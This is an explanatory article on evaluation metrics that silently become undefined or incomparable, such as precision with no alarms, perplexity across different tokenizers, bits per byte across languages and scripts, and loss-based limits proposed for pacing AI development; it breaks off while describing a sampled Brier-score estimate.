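# Metrics that silently become undefined outside the cases they were designed for

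## What it means for a metric to be undefined, and why nobody is warned

In machine learning, a metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour on a set of test cases into a single number. Developers use metrics to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. A metric's number means what its name suggests only under certain conditions, which people seldom write down in full. The metric is undefined when one of those conditions fails, even if the software still prints a number.

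Precision is the simplest example. For a classifier that raises an alarm when an AI agent's action looks harmful, precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the total number of alarms. Nine correct alarms out of ten give a precision of 0.90. If the classifier raises no alarms, its precision is 0/0, which is undefined.

When precision is undefined, the *precision_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, returns 0 and raises a warning instead of stopping the program, according to its documentation. A setting called zero_division lets the user choose 0, 1 or NaN ("not a number", a marker for a missing value), and the library leaves NaN entries out of any average. The warning appears on the screen or in the log of whoever ran the test, but the 0 goes into the results, and a dashboard that averages the results shows only the average.

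Suppose the classifier runs on three small test sets and stays silent on the last one:

| Rule for the silent set | Set A (9 of 10 alarms correct) | Set B (7 of 10 correct) | Set C (no alarms) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Fill in 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Leave the set out | 0.90 | 0.70 | – | 0.80 |

A rival classifier that scores 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60 averages 0.63. It wins if the software fills in 0 and loses under either of the other rules.

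The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that all three rules are in use. Each is defensible. If set C contains no harmful actions, the classifier was right to raise no alarms, and a score of 0 penalizes it for that. If set C contains five harmful actions, the classifier missed all of them, and a score of 1 rewards it anyway. Precision can't distinguish these cases because its formula leaves out every action that didn't trigger an alarm.

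Leaving the set out can inflate the classifier's score, even though it seems neutral. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, by Forman and Scholz, gives a real case from text classification. They split their data into four parts, tested on each in turn, and computed the F-measure, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier catches). In one part the classifier flagged nothing, although there were four true cases to find, so precision was undefined. The average F-measure was 67% with a 0 filled in for that part and 89% with it skipped, because skipping removed the part on which the classifier did worst. Adding up the counts over all four parts before dividing gave 77%, with nothing undefined.

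### Four conditions

A metric's domain is the set of systems, inputs and outcomes for which it has its intended meaning. This differs from the mathematical sense, in which the domain is wherever the formula gives a value. A formula can still give a value outside the metric's domain, and such values cause most of the problems.

Even in the narrow sense, the domain depends on details that look cosmetic. The F-measure, for example, is commonly calculated either from precision and recall or directly from the counts. The two forms agree wherever both are defined. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) counted the arrangements of results for which each form is undefined. Ten test cases can be divided among correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences in 286 ways. The first form is undefined in 66 of these and the second in one.

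Four conditions account for the main failures in AI evaluation.

A ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero. This happens to precision when there are no alarms and to recall when the test set has no true cases. It is the easiest failure to find because the calculation divides by zero.

A correctness score needs a right answer to compare against. If informed people disagree about whether a model should answer a request, "wrongful refusal" has no agreed meaning, yet a program that counts refusals will still produce a percentage. Similarly, a forecast can't be scored for correctness if nobody ever establishes whether the event happened.

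Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, averaged per token. Two models may split the same text into different tokens, in which case their perplexities lack the common unit needed to compare them.

A metric that reports a level needs data from cases both below and above that level. For example, an estimate of the longest task a model can manage is reliable only if the test includes enough tasks that are too long for the model. Without those tasks, the number comes from the shape of a fitted curve.

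Only the empty denominator produces a 0/0. When one of the other conditions fails, the program has no reason to complain.

### Noise, bias, saturation and gaming

Not every flawed metric is undefined. One way to tell is to imagine an evaluator with unlimited money and perfectly careful graders. If the metric is undefined, even that evaluator can't find its true value, because none exists unless somebody changes the question.

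A noisy metric differs from an undefined one because it still estimates something real. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a test on ten participants in which the classifier gets seven right. The accuracy is 0.700, with a 95% interval from 0.348 to 0.933. This estimate is very imprecise, but more participants would narrow the interval.

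A biased metric also has a true value, but its scores are off in a consistent direction. Language models that grade other models' answers are an example. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation, lists position and verbosity among these graders' known biases. An answer can score higher because of where it appears in the order or how long it is. One remedy the review lists is to grade each pair again in the opposite order.

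Saturation happens when a test becomes too easy. If two models both answer all 100 questions correctly, 100% is the correct score for each, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Gaming a metric means raising the score without improving what it stands for. The always-negative rule in Baygin and colleagues never raises an alarm, yet its accuracy is 0.990 on a test set where 1% of cases are positive. That accuracy is well defined and correctly computed, so a team judged on accuracy alone could submit the rule and look excellent. The rule's precision on the same data is 0/0, which is undefined. "Undefined" therefore describes a metric applied to a particular case, not a system or a formula alone.

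An undefined metric is not always easy to distinguish from an uninformative or biased one. A classifier that raises a single alarm has a precision of either 0 or 1, which is defined but tells a reader almost nothing. In practice, this seems little different from raising no alarm at all. More data might help in both cases, if the classifier eventually raises more alarms. Filling in an undefined value introduces bias. In the example from Forman and Scholz, precision was undefined for one part of the data, and one way of handling it lowered the average while the other raised it.

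Undefined values can also make a metric easier to game. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) points out that when lower scores are better, setting every division by zero to 0 can let a classifier get the best possible score by always predicting labels for which the measure is undefined. The paper instead assigns these cases a constant that always puts the classifier at a disadvantage. This removes the incentive, but it may also penalize a classifier that correctly predicts no positives on a test set that contains none.

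### Worst-case bounds

There is an alternative to filling in one number, which is to fill in all of them. Worst-case bounds are the lowest and highest value a metric could take under every way of filling in the missing labels or outcomes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, graders get through 80 of them, and 60 of those pass:

- Lowest possible pass rate: (60 + 0) / 100 = 60%
- Highest possible pass rate: (60 + 20) / 100 = 80%

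Most people would report 60/80, or 75%. That is correct only if the ungraded answers would pass at the same rate as the graded ones. They might not, because graders may have put off the hard ones.

The gap between the bounds depends on coverage, the share of all cases that enter the calculation. Coverage here is 80%, so the gap is the remaining 20 percentage points. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that, in general, the width is the share of missing outcomes times the length of the scale. The bounds therefore range from a single point when nothing is missing to the whole scale, which is no use, when everything is. The paper also shows that any narrower range from the same data requires further information or assumptions.

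The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades that researchers assume too much. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility", in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, is that an inference loses credibility as its assumptions get stronger. The 75% above is more precise than "between 60% and 80%", but readers have less reason to believe it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports that many scientists nevertheless hold to single estimates, and attributes this partly to incentives, since colleagues reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. AI leaderboards seem a clear case of the same habit. They usually have one column for the score, and intervals are awkward to rank.

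For the three test sets at the start, the first two rows of the table give the bounds, and the average precision ranges from 0.53 to 0.87. The earlier interval from 60% to 80% contains a real pass rate, because each of the 20 ungraded answers would get a grade if somebody read it. But set C has no alarms to grade, so it has no true precision, and the interval from 0.53 to 0.87 only shows how much the average depends on the choice of default.

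### Why the failure is silent

Readers often get no warning that a metric is undefined because the code uses a silent default, a value or rule that fills the gap without telling them. Programmers have to choose a default, and their choices differ. XGBoost, a popular library for training decision-tree models, gives a ranked list with no relevant items a score of 1, or 0 if the user adds a minus sign to the metric's name. In scikit-learn, the default for precision is 0, but the default for another measure is NaN, as the documentation of *class_likelihood_ratios* explains.

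Default values are most dangerous when they are plausible. Baygin and colleagues ran identical predictions through scikit-learn under different settings. For a percentage error with a true value of zero, which is infinite, the library printed about 450 trillion, a number nobody would put in a report. But for the always-negative rule, it printed a Matthews correlation coefficient (a measure of how closely predictions track the truth) of 0.000, although the coefficient is undefined in that case. A reader would take this to mean that the rule does no better than chance. That is a fair judgement of the rule, so the substitution is harder to notice.

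*Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests that everyone should use one shared library or evaluation server. This would make published numbers comparable, but the numbers filled in where a metric is undefined would still be meaningless, because everyone would be using the same arbitrary 0.

Readers can't tell from an average score how the code handled individual cases. In *An apple-to-apple comparison of Learning-to-rank algorithms*, Busa-Fekete, Szarvas and colleagues compared six freely available tools for computing a standard score for search results, which runs from 0 to 1. When a query had no relevant documents, the TREC tool gave it 0 and Yahoo's tool gave it 1. On one benchmark, this choice changed the average score by about 0.25, so someone comparing two papers could easily mistake a difference between tools for a large improvement in the algorithm. That shift was the same for every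 algorithm. But a third tool gave 0 to any query with fewer documents than a fixed cutoff, even if those documents were highly relevant, and this rule could change which algorithm came out ahead.

The program would not crash in any of these cases. Forman and Scholz observe that such inconsistencies are harder to detect than bugs that halt execution, and stay "buried in aggregated results" when nobody looks at the intermediate numbers. Forman and Scholz informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that most did not state how the F-measure was computed across the parts of the data.

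The last reason is that people design a metric around the systems they have, and easily overlook a condition that all of those systems meet. The counts in Briscoe and colleagues illustrate this. Precision is undefined when none of the n test cases raises an alarm, and those cases can divide between missed and correctly ignored in n + 1 ways. For ten cases that is 11 of the 286 possible arrangements, or about 4%. For 100 cases it is 101 of 176,851, or less than 0.1%. How often each arrangement occurs depends on the classifier, but a team that always tests on thousands of cases may never see an undefined value until someone breaks the results down by small subgroups or tests a much more cautious model.

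The other conditions can also hold for years. Perplexity gave fair comparisons as long as the models shared a tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens. Estimates of the longest task a model could manage were sound as long as every model still failed the longest tasks. For empty denominators, studies can at least disclose the zero_division setting, which Baygin and colleagues include in their checklist of what every study should report. No library has a comparable setting for a missing right answer or a mismatched unit.

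## Perplexity between models with different tokenizers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Perplexity summarizes, across a whole text, how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Researchers mostly use it on base models, which have been pretrained on a huge body of text but haven't gone through the later training that turns them into assistants.

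Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Its loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 nats, 0.02 gives 3.91 nats, and 1 gives zero.

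Perplexity comes from adding up these losses, dividing by the number of tokens and exponentiating:

- Total loss: L = the sum of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token given everything before it
- Perplexity = exp(L / N), where N is the number of tokens

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, so people often read perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

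Even without averaging, the total loss L measures how far the model can compress the text. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the loss in bits instead of nats (one nat is about 1.443 bits). Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that the total in bits is the smallest size to which anyone who has the model could losslessly compress the text. Practical compression methods get within a couple of bits of this limit on long texts.

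N, the number of tokens, depends on the model's tokenizer and can vary widely for the same text. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a price comparison by Playcode, which sells AI coding tools, gives the token counts for a 2,888-character file of TypeScript code. The file came to 681 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, 788 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 1,178 for Anthropic's newest Claude tokenizer.

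Suppose a GPT-5 model and a Claude model predicted that file equally well, each with a total loss of 700 nats. The GPT-5 model's perplexity would be exp(700/681), or 2.8, and the Claude model's would be exp(700/1,178), or 1.8. The two models would compress the file to the same size, even though the Claude model's perplexity looks much better.

### A ranking that reverses

Dividing by N can also put the worse model first. Take a text of 1,000 bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character) and two models:

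| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Average length of a token | 4 bytes | 5 bytes |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

Model B has the lower total loss, but model A has the lower perplexity, so a table of perplexities would rank model A first. Model B gave the text a probability e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as high as model A did, and would compress it to 87 bytes, compared with 90 for model A.

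Model A's perplexity is lower only because it spreads its loss over more tokens. Model A was, in effect, choosing among 7.4 options every four bytes, while model B was choosing among 11 options every five bytes. These perplexities are in different units, like a price per pound and a price per kilogram, so they can't be compared directly.

Each model's perplexity is still well defined on its own. If the models shared a tokenizer, the token count N would be the same for both, and the model with the lower total loss would always have the lower perplexity.

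Model B uses 20% fewer tokens, so its perplexity is worse than model A's unless its total loss is also at least 20% lower. If B's total loss is anywhere between 400 and 500 nats, it predicts the text better than A but has worse perplexity. Serious competitors rarely differ by as much as 20% in total loss, so a modest difference between tokenizers can decide the ranking.

### Bits per byte

The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes:

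- Bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. Since L is N times the logarithm of the perplexity, the same quantity follows from a published perplexity:

- Bits per byte = (N / number of bytes) × log2(perplexity)

For model A this gives 0.25 × 2.885 = 0.721, and for model B 0.20 × 3.462 = 0.692, which agrees with the table. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (Bauwens, 2024) derives the same formula with characters in place of bytes. The conversion needs the token count N, so if a paper reports perplexity without it, readers can't compare the result with one from a different tokenizer unless they can run the paper's tokenizer on the same text.

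Bits per byte repairs the divisor and nothing else. On a given text, every model now has its loss divided by the same number, so the ranking by bits per byte is simply the ranking by total loss. If something is wrong with the total loss itself, bits per byte inherits the fault. (Comparing across languages, or including models that don't reveal probabilities at all, brings further trouble.)

### When rare words became one easy token

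An older version of the problem arose before tokenizers that split words into pieces became standard, when many language models had a fixed vocabulary of whole words. Any word outside the vocabulary had a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single such word made the loss on the whole text infinite. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the modern example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it may be otherwise.

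The usual fix was to replace every word outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown word" token. This silently turned an infinite loss into an ordinary-looking number. It also made the test easier, because predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one.

Suppose a text has 100 words, ten of them rare, and two models each have a loss of 5 nats per word on the 90 common words. The first model has a large vocabulary and predicts each rare word individually, at 10 nats per word. Its total loss is 550 nats and its perplexity is 245. The second has a small vocabulary and only has to predict the unknown-word token in place of each rare word, at 2 nats per token. Its total loss is 470 nats and its perplexity is 110.

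The model with the smaller vocabulary gets a much lower perplexity because it has fewer words to distinguish. In the extreme case, a model with no vocabulary would turn every word into the unknown-word token, predict that token with certainty, and reach a perfect perplexity of 1.

Both models made 100 predictions here, so the difference in perplexity doesn't come from the divisor, and bits per byte would still favor the small vocabulary. Nobody could reconstruct the original text from the small-vocabulary model's predictions, so its 470 nats don't account for all of that text. A fair test would add the nats needed to spell out the rare words. If that took another 15 nats per rare word, the model's total would be 620 nats, which is higher than the other model's.

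Most current tokenizers avoid the problem because they can fall back on single bytes and so can represent any text. But bits per byte still depends on the bits encoding the exact text whose bytes are counted in the divisor. A preprocessing step that deletes accents or capital letters before scoring would slightly break that condition.

### One text, many cuts

A tokenizer that can fall back on small pieces can split the same string in many ways. It might normally keep "tokens" whole, but its vocabulary may also contain "token" and "s", or "tok" and "ens". If every possible piece were in the vocabulary, a ten-byte string would have 512 possible splits, and each additional byte would double that number.

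A language model gives some probability to each token sequence that spells a given string, so the string's probability is the sum over all of these sequences. Standard practice is to score only the sequence that the tokenizer produces. Suppose that, for the string "tokens", a model gives this sequence a probability of 0.0100 and the other sequences a combined 0.0005. The string's probability is then 0.0105. The usual calculation gives a loss of 4.61 nats, but the correct figure is 4.56, about 1% less.

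To get from tokens to characters, Bauwens has to assume that the probability of the next character given the earlier characters equals its probability given one particular tokenization of those characters. This is exactly true only if every other tokenization has zero probability.

Scoring only the standard tokenization of a string leaves out the probability the model assigns to its other tokenizations, so the resulting bits-per-byte figure is an upper bound on the correct one. This error could change how models rank, because there is no reason to expect it to be the same size for every model.

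Computing the whole sum is infeasible for all but short texts, so researchers have estimated it by sampling cuts. Cao and Rimell argued for this in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021). They tested English and German models and found that counting other cuts could improve perplexity significantly, especially on text unlike the training data. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova and colleagues found that the shortfall from ignoring other cuts was no more than 0.5% of the log-likelihood (the total loss with its sign reversed) in most of their comparisons, although it grew on text with long, complex words.

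These findings are reasonably consistent. Models train almost entirely on standard tokenizations, so they learn to give the alternatives very little probability on ordinary text. This doesn't apply to unusual words, because the model has seldom or never seen their standard tokenizations either.

For most comparisons, the gap is small enough to ignore. In the worked example, model A would need to gain 20 nats more than model B from the extra cuts to catch up, but 0.5% of its loss is only 2.5 nats. The shortcut becomes a concern when the two models are within about 1% of each other, or when the text contains many chemical names or other long technical terms.

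### Normalizing to a reference tokenizer

Taylor and McCoy proposed a different repair on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Their "Weighted Perplexity Benchmark" keeps perplexity but calculates it for every model as if the model had used one reference tokenizer. If model B uses N_B tokens and the reference tokenizer uses N_ref, then:

- Normalized perplexity of B = exp(L_B / N_ref) = perplexity of B, to the power N_B / N_ref

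With model A's tokenizer as the reference, model B's perplexity falls from 11.0 to exp(480/250), or 6.8. Model A's perplexity stays at 7.4, so B now correctly ranks ahead.

Taylor and McCoy applied this to 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 as the reference. That tokenizer cut the text into 288,768 tokens. Google's Gemma needed 2.1% more, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5% more and the French company Mistral's Mixtral models 13.8% more. Four pairs of models in their results change places once the perplexities have a common unit:

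| Lower perplexity before normalizing | Lower perplexity after normalizing |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (4.10, against 4.74) | Gemma 3 27B (4.90, against 4.99) |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B (6.26, against 6.40) | Llama 3.1 8B (6.40, against 6.68) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (8.42, against 8.84) | Llama 4 Scout (8.81, against 9.09) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (9.80, against 10.20) | Llama 3.2 1B (10.20, against 10.63) |

Only four of the 153 pairs among the 18 models are reversed. Most of the models differ so much in size that the choice of tokenizer could not change their ranking. But the reversals fall among close competitors, where someone choosing a model would look at the score. The closest pair is Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral 8x7B. Gemma leads by about 1.1% of the total loss, roughly twice the usual shortfall that Chirkova and colleagues found from ignoring other ways to split the text into tokens.

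Normalized perplexity adds nothing mathematically to bits per byte. It equals 2^(bits per byte × B/N_ref), where B is the number of bytes in the text. B/N_ref is the same for every model, so the two measures always rank models the same way. Bauwens makes the same point about a similar formula that divides by the number of characters.

Taylor and McCoy relate the logarithm of normalized perplexity to the logarithm of model size for 13 models, and find that ten times as many parameters roughly halves normalized perplexity. The logarithm of normalized perplexity is bits per byte times a constant, so plotting bits per byte directly would give an equally good fit with rescaled coefficients.

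The method does offer a familiar scale, since many researchers have a feel for what a perplexity of 5 means but not for 0.6 bits per byte. However, the size of the difference between two models depends on which tokenizer is the reference. Model A's normalized perplexity is 8% higher than model B's when model A's tokenizer is the reference, and 11% higher (12.2 versus 11.0) when model B's is. In bits per byte, the difference is 4% regardless of the reference tokenizer.

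Exponentiation also affects the proposal's headline figure, that tokenization can change perplexity by up to 21.6%, which is the correction for Mixtral 8x7B. The correction for the larger Mixtral 8x22B is 16.3%, although it has the same tokenizer and the same 13.8% excess of tokens. The percentage therefore depends on how good the model is as well as on how its tokenizer splits the text. The correction to loss per token is 13.8% for both models.

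Taylor and McCoy also single out Llama 4 Scout as surprisingly weak, because its normalized perplexity of 8.81 is worse than the 8.08 of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The raw perplexities are 8.84 and 8.08. The two tokenizers produce almost the same number of tokens on this text, so this comparison didn't need normalization.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The choice of unit became a policy question on November 22, 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing AI developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements with the argument. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how such a standard might work. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross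 one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone.

OpenAI's record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. It gives each model's log-perplexity on a fixed set of code that the company took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Log-perplexity is L / N, the value before the final exponentiation that gives perplexity. Raschka explains the chart's figures as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability of each next token, which would make the unit nats per token.

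The evaluation organization METR then analyzed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

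Such a series would be comparable over the years if both the text and the divisor stayed fixed. OpenAI had a fixed text. The divisor could be the number of bytes in the text or the number of tokens from any one tokenizer, because dividing every point by the same number rescales both slopes equally and leaves the ratio of 7.1 unchanged.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to one with about 200,000. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

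A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which can raise log-perplexity per token even when a model predicts the text equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens and that log-perplexity was around 0.60 at the time. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would then score 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. If log-perplexity was falling by 0.022 a year, that increase would cancel almost a year and a half of real progress.

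An uncorrected change would therefore make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. The decline over that period was only about 0.07, so adding back a hidden 0.03 would lower METR's ratio from 7.1 to roughly 5. That would still be an acceleration, and still within METR's own range.

Don't Worry About the Vase draws a more vulnerable conclusion from the same chart. Because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, nearly three years apart, the post infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. But OpenAI changed tokenizers between those two models. If the chart is in nats per token with no correction, equal scores would mean that GPT-5.2 was the better predictor.

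The fall in 2026 is harder to explain this way. According to Playcode's July 2026 count, the GPT-5 models use the 200,000-token vocabulary, so the switch at GPT-4o can't have caused an improvement that began with GPT-5.3. Another switch, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens, could in principle lower the later scores. Anthropic has made such a change. Its newest tokenizer split Playcode's file into 31% more tokens than its predecessor did. A change of that size would lower loss per token by 24% even if prediction didn't improve.

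There are also explanations for the break that are unrelated to units. In *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the break matches what people already knew about OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together around March 2026. This seems to plausibly explain why the early line is so flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Ord also pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code.

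Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, normalizing it to be independent of the tokenizer. The three scores correlated strongly, which makes the choice of code look less worrying, although the study included none of OpenAI's closed models.

The unit matters more when perplexity is used as a limit than when it is used to track a trend. Suppose regulators told developers to stop when loss on the 1,000-byte text fell below 2.2 nats per token. Model A, at 2.0, would breach the limit and model B, at 2.4, would not, even though B predicts the text better. A developer could also stay above the limit by adopting a tokenizer with longer tokens, without making the model any weaker. If the limit were 0.70 bits per byte, model B would breach it and model A would not.

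Even with bits per byte, a developer could still raise a model's loss without making it much less useful, by deliberately making it bad at something trivial, as with Ivanov's model that never outputs a Z. Bits per byte also would not make different companies' published curves comparable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve, but according to Techkoll, METR cautions that the two curves come from different datasets. Some text is more predictable than other text, so two models that each have a loss of 0.5 bits per byte on their own company's data may not be equally good.

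## Where bits per byte fails in its turn

Bits per byte ranks models fairly only when they all predict the same text, each assigns that text a probability, and their task is still to predict text. Comparisons between languages violate the first condition because the text differs.

### The same sentence in different scripts

Computers store nearly all text in an encoding called UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. The length depends on a character's place in Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters. Basic Latin letters come early and take one byte each. Cyrillic letters take two, and Tamil, Georgian, Chinese and Korean characters take three, as Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) explain in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*

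A Chinese character carries much more meaning than a letter, so Chinese sentences still take few bytes. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) puts a Chinese sentence at 0.94 times the bytes of its English equivalent. Other scripts lack this advantage, and *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites ratios of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha and 3.94 for Shan.

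Suppose an English sentence has 100 bytes and its Burmese translation has 351, and two multilingual models predict both:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the English sentence | 80 bits | 88 bits |
| Loss on the Burmese sentence | 160 bits | 140 bits |
| English bits per byte | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Burmese bits per byte | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Average bits per byte | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Both models appear to be better at Burmese than at English, although they need far more bits for Burmese. Model 1 also has the better average, even though model 2 needs 12 fewer bits for the pair. This happens because model 2 needs 20 fewer bits than model 1 in Burmese, a difference of only 0.06 bits per byte, and 8 more in English, a difference of 0.08.

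The extra bytes are mostly easy to predict. The Georgian block of Unicode has only 96 characters, so one byte per character would be enough. UTF-8 spends three, and the first is the same for every Georgian character. Jang and colleagues trained small models on the same text in different encodings, some of them seven times as long as others for Georgian and eight times for Tamil. The models predicted the characters about equally well, so for these two languages the byte count is little more than an accident of the encoding. (Chinese and Korean models did better with shorter encodings.)

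Dividing each language's byte count by its ratio to English is not enough, because the ratio depends on which translations one measures. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) computed these ratios for 1,155 languages in *A Bit of a Problem*, and their main collection gives 5.10 for Burmese, 4.34 for Georgian, 2.37 for Hindi and 1.82 for Russian. A corrected Burmese score would therefore change by 45% depending on whether one used 3.51 or 5.10.

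### Total loss on translated sentences

With a parallel corpus, in which every sentence appears in every language, an evaluator can also compare the total bits needed for each language without dividing by text length. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) recommends parallel text for a related problem, comparing how well tokenizers compress different languages.

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested whether this makes comparisons fair. They trained small models on two parallel corpora, one from the European Parliament with 21 languages and one from the United Nations with six. For each corpus they built a separate model per language and one model for all the languages together, so that every language had the same content in training. They then scored the models on a third set of translated sentences with six metrics. The single-language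 models for the UN corpus gave these results:

| Metric | How it is calculated | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Total loss / tokens | English, Arabic and Chinese all high |
| Perplexity | Exponential of loss per token | Same order as loss per token |
| Bits per character | Total bits / characters | Chinese far from the rest |
| Bits per English character | Total bits / characters in the English version | French far from the rest |
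| Information parity | Bits for the English version / total bits | French far from the rest |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Average of 1 / the correct token's rank among the model's guesses | Similar to loss per token, but steadier during training |

Chinese has an unusually high number of bits per character because it uses so few characters. French appears easier to predict than English when measured by loss per token, but harder when measured by total loss, because its translations are long.

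Bits per English character divides total loss by the same number for every language, so it is equivalent to total loss. Information parity is also equivalent to total loss as long as the English figure stays fixed. But when one multilingual model supplies both figures, its information parity can rise because the model got worse at English.

A model's total loss on a translation depends on the exact wording as well as the meaning. Suppose that the meaning of a sentence takes 30 bits to encode in each of two languages. One language has four equally likely ways to phrase it, which adds 2 bits, and the other has 64, which adds 6. Even perfect models would then have total losses of 32 and 36 bits. Attributing a difference in total loss to the models therefore assumes that the translators neither added nor removed information and that the languages offer equal freedom of wording.

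Poelman and de Lhoneux used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators, to test how much wording matters. Two of the versions were ordinary translations, and two were paraphrases that departed from them as far as possible. They counted a comparison as inconsistent if the English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores, because the choice of German version then decided which language looked easier. This happened for 47% to 52% of the sentences, depending on the metric and the model. If the languages didn't differ and the English sentence were effectively a fifth paraphrase, its score would fall between the German scores 60% of the time. So for single sentences, the language made little difference compared with the wording.

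Averages were more reliable. In all four German sets as the translators wrote them, loss per token was between 6.43 and 6.64 nats, below the 6.91 for English. The ranking of the two languages became ambiguous only when Poelman and de Lhoneux rearranged the sets to put the easiest version of every sentence in one and the hardest in another. Nobody would build such a test set by accident, but even the original sets differ by 0.2 nats because of wording alone, so a gap of that size between two languages would mean very little.

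Poelman and de Lhoneux conclude that none of the metrics is universally comparable. Bits per byte can still be used to compare two models on the same text, because it puts their scores in the same unit. Claiming that one language is harder to model than another requires stronger assumptions than having a parallel corpus justifies.

### A model that can only be sampled

Some models give no probability for a text, so there is no loss from which to calculate bits per byte. "Continuous Autoregressive Language Models" (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such model, called CALM. A separate network compresses each group of four tokens into a vector (a list of 128 numbers) and can recover the tokens with over 99.9% accuracy. CALM writes text one vector at a time, which takes a quarter as many steps as writing one token at a time.

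At each step, an ordinary model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. CALM can't do the same for vectors because there are infinitely many possible ones. Instead, its last layers take in random noise, and the noise determines which vector comes out. Running the step again produces another sample, but it doesn't give the probability of the four tokens that actually came next.

That probability does exist, as the chance that random noise would lead to those four tokens. Perplexity is therefore still meaningful here, but it can't be computed in practice, and counting samples is a very poor way to estimate it. If the right tokens have one chance in a million, a thousand samples will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimated loss will be infinite. CALM's training loss doesn't help either, because its size depends on the compression network, much as perplexity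 depends on the tokenizer.

Shao and colleagues used the Brier score, an old measure for grading probability forecasts. In their version, higher is better:

- Brier score = 2P(y) − the sum of P(x)² over every possible outcome x

Here y is the token that came next. Suppose it is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. A model that gives these probabilities scores 0.52 on average, and a model that gives "tea" a probability of 1 averages 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.20. If the score were just P(y), the overconfident model would average 0.60 and the accurate one 0.52.

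Both parts of the formula can be estimated from samples:

1. Give the model the real text up to some point and draw two samples of the next token.
2. Add one point for each sample that matches the real next token.
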